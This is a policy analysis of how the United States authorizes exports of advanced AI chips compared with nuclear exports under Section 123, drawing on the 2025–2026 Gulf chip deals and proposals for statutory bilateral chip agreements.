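# Proposals for statutory bilateral agreements governing large AI chip exports

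## How the United States authorizes chip exports and nuclear exports

The United States controls exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and civil nuclear goods under separate laws. A company can export a reactor or reactor fuel only after the United States has concluded an agreement with the buyer's government, on terms set by Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. No law requires such an agreement for chips, and a company that exports them needs at most a licence from the Commerce Department, however large the sale. Proposals for statutory chip agreements would adopt part of the nuclear model by requiring the United States to reach a public agreement with a partner government (one that buys or hosts American chips and is not an adversary) before the largest exports could go ahead.

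### Why the number of chips matters

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Developers use the chips for training, which means building a model by processing huge datasets, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

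Developers of leading AI models link many thousands of chips in data centers, so what a country gains from buying chips depends on how many it buys as much as on their type. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licenses to sell the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X to China, and capped shipments at half of each chip's US sales. Khawam estimates that this cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is about twice what Chinese factories are expected to produce in 2026, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones.

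Regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of each operation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP and also limits their memory bandwidth. TPP is added up across chips, and a November 2026 rule sets the threshold for a "significant" volume of computing at 12 million TPP. About 570 chips just under the January ceiling would reach that threshold.

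### Chip licences under the Export Control Reform Act

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch. For chips, it did so in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues and enforces the regulations under that act, which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. After the first shipment, a buyer who sends a controlled chip to another country, or transfers it to another user in the same country, may also need permission.

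Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, the destination, the buyer and its parent company, and how the buyer will use the chip. The export rules sort destinations into country groups, which determine which countries need a licence for which goods. A country can belong to several groups. Countries in group A:5 receive the most favourable treatment (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*). The D groups cover countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 for missile technology. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

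The list of destinations that need a chip licence has changed repeatedly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing scheme for the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and afterwards enforced the licence requirement only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or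 the president's national security adviser. (Following an executive order, the November rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had AI.)

Before 19 November 2026, a shipment of high-end GPUs to a data center in Malaysia did not need a licence based on destination alone, because Malaysia is in none of the three D groups. Since then, the exporter has needed one unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. The same shipment to Germany does not need a licence because of its destination, but it does need one if the data center has a Chinese parent company or if the exporter knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

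That last condition is new. In 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, export controls therefore did not stop a data center from offering remote access (the use of its chips over a network) to customers in countries where shipping the chips themselves required a licence. The new control also covers later changes of use. If a data center buys its chips for permitted customers and afterwards starts selling large volumes of computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting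 GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also loosened controls by deleting the control-list entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

The Bureau can also move countries between groups. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Under the enforcement policy of the time, leaving D:4 would have ended the licence requirement for chips. The Bureau kept the requirement for the UAE but waived it for UAE government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies, and a list of American AI companies and their local subsidiaries (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The change took effect on 10 July, the day it went on public display. ECRA exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first, so neither the public nor Congress had a formal say beforehand.

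When the rules require a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews the application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means the Bureau will probably refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In 2025, the administration had already announced a ban on sales of the weaker H20 to China and reversed it within months.

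Approval usually comes with conditions. For the January policy on China, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists certifications that US supply is sufficient, third-party testing in the United States, checks on customers, and safeguards on remote access. These duties fall on companies, with the exporter certifying and the Chinese buyer screening its own customers, and the Chinese government makes no commitments. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, saw "significant verification challenges" in the arrangement because buyers can redirect the chips once the chips are in China.

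Besides conditions, exports can involve assurances, which are promises by a foreign company or government about how it will use and protect the goods. Some are routine. For example, a long-standing exception in the export rules lets a company send certain controlled software and technology to the UAE without a licence if it first obtains a written assurance about re-exports. Others come from governments as part of a political bargain, as in the Gulf chip deals of 2025. ECRA lets the executive branch decide whether to ask for a government's assurance before chips are exported and what the assurance should contain.

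Congress does not review chip export licences. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would introduce congressional review for sales to China and other countries of concern, but not for sales to partner countries.

### Nuclear exports: an agreement first, then a licence

Section 123 (42 U.S.C. § 2153) forbids significant civil nuclear cooperation with another country until an agreement with that country is in place. "Significant" cooperation covers reactors, their critical parts, and reactor fuel. The State Department negotiates the agreement with the technical help and concurrence of the Department of Energy, and consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote US defence and security and poses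 no unreasonable risk to them. The agreement then goes to Congress, which has a fixed period to block it by passing a law.

The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, updated in July 2025, lists 26 agreements in force. They cover 50 countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Taiwan, and most run for 30 years. China and Russia are both on the list, so having a Section 123 agreement does not mean that a country is friendly with the United States.

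*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), describes nuclear cooperation agreements as frameworks that authorize cooperation without guaranteeing it. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorization. Before granting a licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews many of the same issues covered by the agreement for the particular shipment, including safeguards, physical security and US consent to any retransfer. The executive branch must also find that the export would not harm US defence and security. If the Commission concludes that an export fails the legal tests, the president can still authorize it by executive order, but must send the order to Congress with an explanation.

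The two steps can be years apart, as they were for the first agreement with China. Congress approved that agreement in 1985 but barred any licences under it until the president certified that China would use the goods only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March, about thirteen years after it was concluded.

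Some nuclear trade needs no agreement. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items with nuclear applications much as it licenses chips, and the Secretary of Energy can authorize many transfers of unclassified know-how, such as reactor designs and operator training, under a separate procedure. Congress requires an agreement only for the goods that matter most to a weapons programme. A chip law would need a similar threshold, based on the number of chips or their combined performance.

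### The nine criteria of Section 123

Section 123a lists nine criteria, the terms that an agreement must contain. A few words in them have special meanings. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear goods stay in their agreed use, and for nuclear material the IAEA carries out most of this work. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium and enriched uranium, the substances from which a state could make a bomb. "Sensitive nuclear technology" is non-public information that matters for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or producing heavy water. In plain words, and in the order of the statute, the criteria are:

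1. The partner government guarantees that safeguards will stay on everything transferred, and on special nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner controls the items, even if the agreement ends.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons must keep IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of continued US supply.
3. The partner guarantees that it will not use transferred items, or special nuclear material made with them, for nuclear explosives, for research on or development of them, or for any other military purpose.
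4. The United States may demand the return of transferred material and equipment, and of special nuclear material made with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive or ends an agreement that provides for IAEA safeguards.
5. The partner guarantees that it will not pass transferred material, facilities or restricted data, or special nuclear material made with them, to unauthorized persons or beyond its own control without US consent.
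6. The partner guarantees adequate physical security for transferred nuclear material and for special nuclear material used in or made with transferred material or facilities.
7. The partner guarantees that nobody will enrich or reprocess transferred material, or material used in or made with transferred items, or alter the form of its most sensitive kinds, without prior US approval.
8. The partner guarantees that it will store plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium obtained under the agreement only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
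9. The partner guarantees that special nuclear material and nuclear facilities which it produces or builds with transferred sensitive nuclear technology will come under all the same requirements.

The primer by Kerr and Nikitin presents this list in only eight bullets because it combines the ban on military use (criterion 3) with the right of return (criterion 4). Under the statute, criterion 4 does not apply to agreements with nuclear-weapon states, which for these purposes are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Agreements on military nuclear cooperation, which rest on other sections of the act, are exempt from several of the criteria.

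Seven of the nine criteria are guarantees that the partner government gives. Criterion 4 is a right of the United States, and criterion 2 is a condition on future supply. Criterion 2 also has by far the widest reach, because it applies to all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those the United States has not contributed to. The other eight apply to what the United States supplied and what is produced with it. Most of the criteria name the products as well as the supplied goods because a reactor turns uranium fuel into plutonium, which is more dangerous, and a promise about the fuel alone would not cover it.

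Some of the criteria leave decisions for later. Under criterion 7, for instance, a partner can ask years after signing for consent to reprocess American fuel. The Secretary of Energy grants consent through what the act calls a subsequent arrangement, and must first publish a finding in the *Federal Register* that the arrangement would not harm US defence and security.

Negotiators can ask for more than the nine criteria. The UAE's 2009 agreement is nicknamed the "gold standard" because the UAE did more than the law required by giving up enrichment and reprocessing and agreeing to bring a stricter inspection protocol with the IAEA into force. To drop a criterion, negotiators need an exemption from the president, and Congress must then approve the agreement by law before it takes effect.

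### Five features of a statutory agreement

Five features of the nuclear system together define a statutory agreement. A law requires the agreement before certain exports. The same law sets the criteria that every agreement must meet. The partner government makes commitments in its own name. Congress reviews the text before it enters into force. Finally, the terms are public. The president sends Congress the full text and an unclassified State Department assessment of how it meets each criterion, with a classified annex to the assessment.

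| Feature | Section 123 agreement | Chip licence today |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Yes. No significant export without an agreement | In part. ECRA authorizes licensing but requires no agreement |
| Fixed criteria | Yes. Nine, in the statute | No. The Commerce Department sets conditions and can change them |
| Commitments by the partner government | Yes, in every agreement | Sometimes, through separate assurances |
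| Review by Congress | Yes, before entry into force | No |
| Published terms | Yes, apart from the classified annex | In part. The rules are public, individual licences are not |

Chip export rules contain fixed numbers, such as the 12 million TPP threshold, that are legally binding on exporters. But these numbers are set in regulations, which the executive branch can rewrite without Congress, as it did with the country groups and the China policy within a single year. The nine nuclear criteria are set in the Atomic Energy Act, so Congress would have to amend the Act to remove one permanently.

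## Confidential conditions and published terms: the Gulf chip deals

In May 2025 President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced deals to send large numbers of American AI chips to the Gulf. The Commerce Department later licensed some of those sales under security conditions it did not publish. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for sales to G42, the UAE's main AI company, and the conditions that depended on those licences appear to have ended too. A promise in a Section 123 agreement would not have ended just because the department stopped requiring licences.

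### What the governments announced in May 2025

American companies already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia before Trump's trip to the Gulf. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it remained in force when the administration abandoned that rule just before the trip. This meant the administration could offer licences in its negotiations.

On 15 May the American and Emirati governments agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The public account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. It mentions joint commitments to protect critical technologies but does not list them. The two governments plan a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a 5 GW cluster, promise to ease investment by UAE funds in the United States, and give themselves 30 days to set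 up a working group.

According to a U.S. Department of Commerce press release of the same day, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, which has links to the Emirati state, would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, meaning the passing of chips to users the United States has not approved. Both governments would tighten checks on the customers who rent computing power there. The White House said the UAE had also committed to pay for American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

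The best-known term of the deal, that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, appears in none of these statements and comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. According to press reports collected in *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, a fifth of those chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE. At full size the campus could hold 2.5 million chips, while the largest cluster in the world at the time had 200,000. Saudi Arabia was to start with 18,000. The analysis also listed details that nobody outside the talks knew, including who could use the data centers remotely, what security information Washington would receive and what penalties it could impose.

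The Emirati side disclosed somewhat more about safeguards. UAE Perspectives (2025), which carried a statement by the UAE's ambassador in Washington, described a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. This outline leaves open who conducts the audits, how often, and what happens if G42 fails one.

### The licences of November 2025

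The chips were slow to arrive. In October 2025 the administration reportedly approved Nvidia exports to a few companies in the UAE but left out G42. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to own the most advanced chips and house them safely.

On 19 November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. According to Business Recorder, 35,000 chips of this generation cost roughly $1 billion. They would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, or 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. Both buyers had wanted far more. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts G42's earlier request at 100,000 chips a year and Humain's goal at 600,000 over three years.

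The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when the department announced the approvals. The department did not disclose what the companies had to report, how they had to protect the buildings and networks, or what would count as a violation. According to Just Security, the licences also limited remote access from China, and the department reportedly granted them only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

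The buyer also disclosed some details. Presight, a company in the G42 group, announced that the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and that it had approval under Commerce Department guidelines. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that the environment follows American cybersecurity standards such as NIST SP 800-53, a public catalogue of security controls. In March 2026 a working group of the two governments met, and the State Department reaffirmed the UAE's access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The ambassador said in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* that the first batch of chips reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the deal, but Just Security notes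 that nobody said how many chips there were.

### The rule of July 2026

Two months later the Commerce Department moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, in a rule that took effect on 10 July and appeared in the *Federal Register* on 14 July. The rule freed two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, from the chip licence requirement. The American companies on the rule's list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

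Commercial buyers outside the list still need a licence after the change. So do Emirati state-owned corporations, because the general approval covers only government agencies proper. Just Security therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the department had lifted its restrictions on AI chip exports to the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country. The Bureau does intend to "favorably review" licence applications that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

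The change is large for the companies on the list, though. The rule sets no limit on how many chips they may buy and no security standard for the data centers that will hold them. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, the only penalty is that they must submit a new application to keep it, which the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule never defines "U.S. companies". Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but the rule does not require it.

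The Federal Register notice attributes the upgrade to the UAE's military and commercial ties to the United States, its support in the conflict with Iran, and its commitment to effective export controls. Just Security saw no new Emirati security commitment in return. The upgrade may have been in return for the UAE keeping its promises of May 2025, but outsiders cannot easily check this because neither government has published those promises.

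### What happened to the licence conditions

The conditions on G42 existed only as terms of export licences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, a licence for goods such as chips covers a stated quantity and value. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer and, where the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. The Bureau can revise or revoke the licence at any time without notice.

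Since 10 July, exporters have been able to sell chips to G42 without applying for a licence. They check the list of approved companies, screen the sale against the general controls on end uses and end users, and ship. The Bureau therefore issues no licence in which it could set a quantity limit or a reporting duty. It expected the rule as a whole, which also covers many goods other than chips, to reduce applications by about 50 a year. In *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring urged exporters to check promptly whether they could move licensed shipments and pending applications to a licence exception.

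The conditions that G42 accepted to get the chips delivered in May appear to have lapsed in July, after about two months. Under section 750.7(i) of the regulations, exporters and foreign buyers who agreed to licence conditions are "no longer bound by these conditions" once the goods can be exported without a licence. This clause was added in 1999 as a clarification.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has not published a reading of the clause for G42's chips. Its closest guidance, in the *SNAP-R FAQs*, concerns Validated End-Users, which are foreign companies approved in advance to receive certain goods. When those goods stop needing a licence, the programme's conditions no longer apply to new shipments or to the buyer's "ongoing use" of goods it already has. This guidance covers a different kind of authorization, but it applies the same clause, which makes it hard to argue that G42 is still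 bound.

Some controls survived. The chips remain subject to the export rules, so G42 needs permission to pass them to a company that is not on the list. The Bureau can still punish violations from before July. The general controls on end uses and end users, in part 744 of the regulations, also apply to approved companies. In November 2026 the Bureau added its new control on remote access to the same part, so a data center run by G42 now needs a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China. No such limit applied between July and November. The November control governs who uses the computing power, whereas the licence conditions had also covered security and reporting.

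G42 may well keep its safeguards anyway. Its American partners may require them by contract. G42 has also announced its own assurance framework, intended to build compliance checks and cryptographic records into its data centers, but it adopted that framework voluntarily and can change it.

Humain received its approval on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips and on conditions that the department described in the same words. Humain's conditions still apply, however, because Saudi Arabia received no upgrade in July. Some of G42's chips could end up with conditions while others have none. If G42's approval expires in April 2027, new shipments will need licences again and the Bureau can attach new conditions to them. Section 750.7(i) has no provision for reviving old conditions, and the chips that G42 buys in the nine months before the expiry will never have had any.

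### What a statutory agreement would have changed

If a law modelled on Section 123 had been in force in 2025 and had covered sales of this size, the UAE would have made its promises as a government, in a text that Congress had seen, before the first large shipment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department could still have moved the UAE to group A:5, and could have waived individual licences if the law left licensing to the department. But it could not have waived the agreement, because an agency cannot cancel a statutory requirement by regulation. Congress would have had to change the law, unless the law already included a power of waiver.

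Congress might have agreed to the waiver. Middle East AI News reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress values the partnership with the UAE highly. A statutory agreement would have made the waiver a public decision with recorded votes, which were not needed for the July rule.

For the chips already in Abu Dhabi, how long the promises last matters more than whether they are public. The first criterion for nuclear cooperation agreements keeps safeguards on everything transferred for as long as the partner controls it, even if the agreement ends. Section 750.7(i) releases the buyer from licence conditions as soon as the United States relaxes its licensing requirements. Without a clause like the nuclear one, a published chip agreement could lapse just as the licence conditions did.

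| Commitment | What the public can read | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | Short official summaries | The governments have published no exit terms |
| Conditions on G42's licence, November 2025 | Five words | They lapse when the chips no longer need a licence |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Descriptions by G42 and the UAE | G42 can change it, unless unpublished terms prevent this |
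| UAE rule, July 2026 | Full text | The Commerce Department can amend it |
| Agreement on the nuclear model | Full text | Safeguards continue after the agreement ends |

Even under an agreement, if G42 had rented chips to a forbidden customer, American officials would have had to find out and decide whether to act, and an administration that values the relationship may prefer not to. Licences allow a quicker response, because the Bureau can revoke one overnight. The nuclear system uses both agreements and licences for this reason, and a chip law that replaced licences with agreements would lose the quicker response.

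### The case for publishing the terms

Critics and supporters of the Gulf deals have both asked for clearer terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds gaps in the governance and oversight of the Saudi and Emirati projects and recommends formal mechanisms and a common framework for such deals. Publishing the terms is only one part of that, but without it Congress and outside researchers cannot check whether a buyer meets its conditions. In July 2026, even an expert could not have told from the November 2025 statement exactly which protections had just lapsed.

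Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute supports the deals and wants their conditions published for commercial reasons. In a January 2026 memo, he argues that publishing the security and reporting requirements would replace a vague mandate with clear steps to follow, so chipmakers and data center operators could invest with some certainty. It would also give every trusted partner the same standards on site security, cybersecurity and leakage to restricted countries. At present, a company in Kuwait or Kenya that wants chips on G42's terms cannot find out what G42 had to do to get them.

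The sharpest demands come from Democrats in Congress, who allege a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. His firm Aryam invested $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats. The families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded that cryptocurrency company. According to a letter released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, Tahnoon bought the stake days before the inauguration in January 2025, and the Trump family received about $187 million. The public learned of the purchase a year later from the *Wall Street Journal*, after the May deal and the November licences. In a statement the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on the day the UAE rule took effect, Senator Elizabeth Warren put the president's own gain at $263 million.

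Officials have answered little of this directly. At a House hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, declined to say whether he had discussed the UAE controls with Witkoff. The State Department's inspector general acknowledged two senators' request for an investigation but did not commit to one, Middle East Eye reported. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the UAE's upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

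The allegation that the investment bought favourable treatment rests largely on the order of events, which cannot prove it. Just Security, which is critical of the upgrade, also suggests an ordinary diplomatic motive, to reward the UAE for its support in the war with Iran. Published terms would have allowed a comparison between G42's duties and Humain's. If G42 had accepted the same duties, the suspicion would be weaker, and if it had received easier ones, the department would have had to explain why. Publishing the terms would not have revealed the investment itself, which is a matter for financial disclosure rules.

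### The case for confidentiality

The reasons for secrecy are easier to infer from the law and the parties' interests than from any public defence of it. Congress imposed part of the secrecy through section 1761(h) of ECRA, which protects licence applications and licences from release unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest. Exporters rely on this protection because an application can reveal customers, prices and technical plans to competitors.

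Data center operators have a more pressing concern, which is physical attack. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and a video from Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the Stargate campus, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi project. A document describing the campus's backup power, guard posts and network layout would help attackers as well as thieves. That is a reason to withhold site plans, but not all of the conditions. G42's environment follows a public American standard, and naming that standard has not given attackers a site's layout.

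Keeping the UAE's promises confidential puts American negotiators in a worse position than publishing them would, because the concessions it received are already public. Negotiators want confidentiality so that they have room to bargain. The Commerce Department had different things to gain from Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and every buyer will treat a concession to an earlier one as the starting point. But other governments can already read exactly what the UAE received, though not what it promised. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template for other Gulf and strategic partners, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment.

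A partner government may have its own reasons to keep terms confidential. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the country. A published promise to keep Chinese companies away from American chips would harm Abu Dhabi's relations with Beijing more than a private one. Yet the UAE has advertised its audits and American oversight when it thought they would help its case in Washington. Its most likely objection is to clauses that name China, and a drafter could refer to categories of restricted users instead.

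Judging by the Gulf deals, speed is the weakest of these arguments. The two governments could announce a framework during a state visit because they did not have to publish or defend its terms. The licences then took six months, and the first chips reached the UAE six months after that. Soliman of the Middle East Institute attributes such delays to "regulatory fog" and warns that they reduce the return on chips, which stay at their peak only briefly. A public agreement would take longer to conclude, but later buyers and exporters would know the requirements before they applied.

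### The nuclear compromise

Under Section 123, the agreement is public and the State Department's assessment of it is unclassified, so anyone can read what the partner has promised. Only the intelligence about whether the partner will keep those promises is classified. The department puts it in an annex that goes only to Congress, which it prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence.

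Negotiators can bargain in private until they have a text. In November 2025, the month of the Humain licence, American and Saudi officials announced that they had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation. The House Republican Policy Committee noted that they had released few details. But the president must send Congress the full text of an agreement before American companies can export a reactor to Saudi Arabia. No current law requires the president to send Congress the conditions on Humain's chips.

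For G42, a public text could have named the permitted users, the security standard, the inspection rights and the consequences of a breach. The assessment would have covered how well the UAE enforces its own export controls. The annex would have contained intelligence about G42's dealings with Chinese companies and any classified findings about weaknesses at particular sites.

Commercial secrets fit this scheme less well. A customer list or a chip price is sensitive without being classified, so a chip law would need a separate protected category for them. The Bureau's procedure for public comments could serve as a model. Companies that comment on its November 2026 rule may mark business information as confidential, but they must give the legal grounds for withholding it and also submit a public version.

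## What analysts and agencies have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a draft law that would apply the Section 123 model to AI chips. Analysts often compare chips with uranium, and several have proposed agreements with the governments that buy chips, but none of their proposals includes a US statute that would require these agreements or give Congress a vote on them. Bills such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes as arms-sale-style oversight, would involve Congress, but only in sales to adversaries. A drafter could still borrow much from the closest proposals, including standard terms for partner governments and a threshold number of chips at which those terms would apply.

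### Comparisons with nuclear controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known comparison between AI chips and nuclear material. For chip security, it proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", arguing that the amount of computing determines what a model can do much as the amount of fissile material determines a bomb's yield. It cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls. An exporting country could follow this advice through strict licensing alone, without any promise from the buyer's government, so the comparison is not a proposal for a Section 123 agreement.

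*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty written for a different purpose, but one of its articles covers trade in chips. A new international body would track every sale. Members could normally sell chips to each other, while sales to anyone outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment would not be presumed approved even between members, and the treaty's executive council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. A buyer's government would make its commitments to all the members, rather than to the United States as it does under a Section 123 agreement. The draft is also less strict than Section 123 toward outsiders, since a presumption of denial allows exceptions and Section 123 forbids significant nuclear exports to any country without an agreement.

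Cullen O'Keefe made an older proposal in "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay in the online journal Lawfare. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, which led to American nuclear cooperation agreements. O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and coordinate so that countries outside the group could not undercut them. This is close to the original nuclear bargain, in which countries got access to technology in return for restraint. O'Keefe described the coalition's aims but not the terms of any particular agreement.

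### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT restricts members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise restrict exports of "large quantities" of the most advanced AI chips to states that do not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A non-compliant state could buy chips again once it came into compliance.

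Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records its owner from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that responsibility for a missing chip falls on its last recorded holder. Inspectors audit sellers and data centers at random.
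3. New chips must have security features in the hardware. One feature checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal. Another would stop the chip from working unless it regularly received a signed approval.
4. Members withhold large quantities of chips from states outside the system.

Only the last phase requires the buyer's government to act. The United States and a few allies could complete the first three by regulating their own companies, because the supply chain is concentrated. Belfield notes that each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. A statutory agreement and a registry could therefore each be set up without the other, although inspectors could check a buyer's promises much more easily with a list of the chips it was supposed to hold.

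The difficulty is that no agency exists to set and check the safeguards. Belfield calls inspections of data centers a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. A bilateral law could take effect sooner, with American officials as inspectors, but a partner government may find these inspectors harder to accept than international staff.

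Belfield raises three objections to the plan. It rewards smuggling and home-grown chip industries, it divides the world into states that may and may not hold large numbers of chips, and China may see it as hostile. The reply to all three is that American export controls already have these effects. That answer is fair for China, which faces tight controls today, but weaker for a partner such as Germany, which would have to accept a new condition. Smuggling also looks like a larger problem than it did in September 2024, when Belfield wrote that most assessments found diversion relatively small. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites a June 2025 analysis that put the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000.

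### Agreements tailored to each partner

Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, wants the United States to negotiate bilateral agreements customized to each partner, and she names six priority countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could host large data centers if they accepted security standards, checks on customers, and measures to prevent chips from being diverted to China. For the UAE, the security requirements of the abandoned Diffusion Rule would serve as a baseline. Brazil would have to prevent Chinese companies from using frontier levels of computing remotely, and in return would get help with AI in areas such as agriculture. India and the United States would design their agreement together. Australia and the United Kingdom could host the most advanced AI training, which Egan would otherwise keep in the United States. The precedent is Pine Gap, the joint intelligence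 base in central Australia that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966.

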